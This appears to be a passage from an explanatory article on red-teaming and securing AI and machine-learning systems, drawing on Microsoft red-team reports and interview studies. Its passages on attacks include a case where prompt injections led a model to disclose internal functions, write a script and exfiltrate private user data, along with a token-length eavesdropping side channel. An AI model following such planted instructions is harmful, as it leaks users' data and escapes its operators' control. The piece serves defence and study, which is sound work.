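Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite research in which an eavesdropper worked out the content of encrypted chatbot replies from the lengths of their tokens, the pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. Fixing this required changing how the service transmitted the replies.

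*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* concludes that attacks on the whole system often work best, and that red teams should look for familiar flaws as well as new ones. It doesn't give success rates for attacks on the whole system or on the model alone. Only one of its five case studies is about a traditional software flaw. The other four deal with how models behave, including whether a language model could help automate scams and how a chatbot responds to someone in distress.

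Some attacks need weaknesses in both the model and the system around it. In one operation, a red team used hand-written prompt injections to learn about a system's internal functions, get the model to write a script, and extract private user data. The model followed instructions it should have ignored, and the system then ran the script. Fixing either fault might have stopped the attack.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted text may produce any output and may reveal any private information in its input. An assistant that reads email from strangers therefore shouldn't be able to send out company files without someone's approval.

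The model's resistance still matters. If a model follows one planted instruction in 1,000 instead of one in two, an attacker needs on average 1,000 emails rather than two. Defenders get many more chances to notice the attack, and an attacker with only one chance will probably fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend improving both the model and the system around it to make attacks cost more than they are worth.

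### What it means to repair a model

Engineers fix ordinary software by changing the faulty code, as they did with FFmpeg. On Security Unlocked, Anderson called patching an AI system "a really gnarly issue". A model's mistakes come from the same weights as its correct answers, so it is difficult to fix the mistakes without affecting the correct answers.

Even the simple spam filter from earlier has this problem. A spammer has been getting a message through by adding "agenda" and "minutes", which each lower its score by 1.5. Suppose the company responds by setting the weight of "agenda" to 0. A genuine email about a free prize draw, with an agenda for the staff party, used to score 3.5 and now scores 5, which is above the threshold of 4, so the filter quarantines it. The spammer replaces "agenda" with a second "minutes", and the spam still scores 3.

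Retraining the whole model can cause similar problems that are harder to see. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* that there is no clear way to check that a patched model performs as well as the old one and no longer has the same weakness. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so the new version may make the same mistakes.

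Other software may also depend on the old model. Evtimov and colleagues found systems that stored a model's outputs and relied on later outputs following the same pattern. Engineers had to run the old and new versions side by side until the new one had processed enough data, so known vulnerabilities often remained for long periods.

The researchers found it more practical to leave the model unchanged and guard it with separate checks, which engineers could update quickly. But they warn that attackers can probably fool models that screen inputs. A fixed rule about the final action, such as a limit on how many virtual machines share a host, is harder to evade because it doesn't depend on inferring the attacker's intent.

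Sometimes the quickest fix is to switch the model off. Microsoft did this in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post racist messages. A company can't easily switch off a model that assigns every virtual machine to a server, or one already installed on customers' devices.

After a repair to a service like Azure's, a red team would need to repeat several parts of the exercise:

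- Try to read the files again from the original account and from others with similar roles.
- Replay the adversarial examples that worked before.
- Prepare new examples, with full knowledge of the repair.
- Run ordinary requests to see whether the service has become worse for honest users.

The new examples are the most informative. Old ones may fail only because retraining moved the boundary slightly, and a real attacker would try again. The team also needs to try enough new examples, because even if none of 20 works, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate still extends to about 16%.

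Restricting access to the files doesn't help if an attacker has already copied them. If the company keeps the same model, that attacker still knows as much as before. If the company can't rule out such copying from its logs, the team should also test the repaired service using the old model or data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, an approach Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language models. They note that a repair can introduce new risks and suggest that attackers and defenders may do better by working together continuously.

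### Who is responsible?

Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a model developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that answered the question, 22 said they didn't have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Most of the organisations were in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, so others may have been less prepared.

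Some organisations left security to their suppliers. One that bought machine learning as a service expected the provider to make the algorithms robust. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning toolkits already included protection against adversarial inputs. But even a provider that makes its algorithms robust can't protect a customer who gives the whole company read access to the training data.

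Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, found similar confusion inside companies. They interviewed 21 people who built models or prepared data for them. Only one had tested a model for adversarial weaknesses before release, and none monitored models for adversarial attacks. Different participants named security programmers, web developers, IT staff and the company's owner when asked who should defend the model.

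Several also misunderstood the attacks. One thought adversarial examples were possible only if someone got deep inside the company's systems, although its models were available through an API. Another assumed that the security team's general protections were enough. Both relied on a version of the argument for ordinary security without checking whether it applied to their service.

Mink and colleagues found that data engineers, modellers and security staff knew little about each other's work. The Azure attack depended on this kind of gap. Whoever sets storage permissions may not know that a dataset is enough to rebuild a model, and whoever trains the model may not know who can read the dataset. Making one person responsible for the whole path from dataset to model would cost less than most technical defences.

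Financial concerns can also keep a company from making its model more secure. One participant who had worked on models for a bank said accuracy was very important to the bank, so its security staff should adapt rather than the modellers. Raff and colleagues try to calculate this trade-off, but few companies could do the same without first measuring how often anyone attacks them.

These samples are small, and Mink and colleagues recruited theirs through Upwork, a website for freelancers. They wanted to find out why companies lacked defences, not how many did. Practice may also have improved since 2023.

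### What published exercises leave out

Published cases are a poor guide to how common a weakness is, because companies have good reasons not to publish a flaw they haven't fixed and little reason to write about an exercise that found nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe only five of their team's more than 80 operations in detail, and Anderson said that Microsoft had made only parts of the Azure engagement public.

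A published success shows that a route existed for that team at that time. To estimate how likely an attacker is to use it, we would also need to know how many exercises failed, what access each team started with and how often real attackers try. Suppose a company runs 80 exercises and teams reach the model through an ordinary login in 20 of them. If the company publishes just five of those 20, the route succeeds in every exercise readers see, although it worked in only a quarter of all the exercises.

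The small number of reported attacks on models is weak evidence too. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for adversarial attacks, so their companies could have been attacked several times without knowing it.
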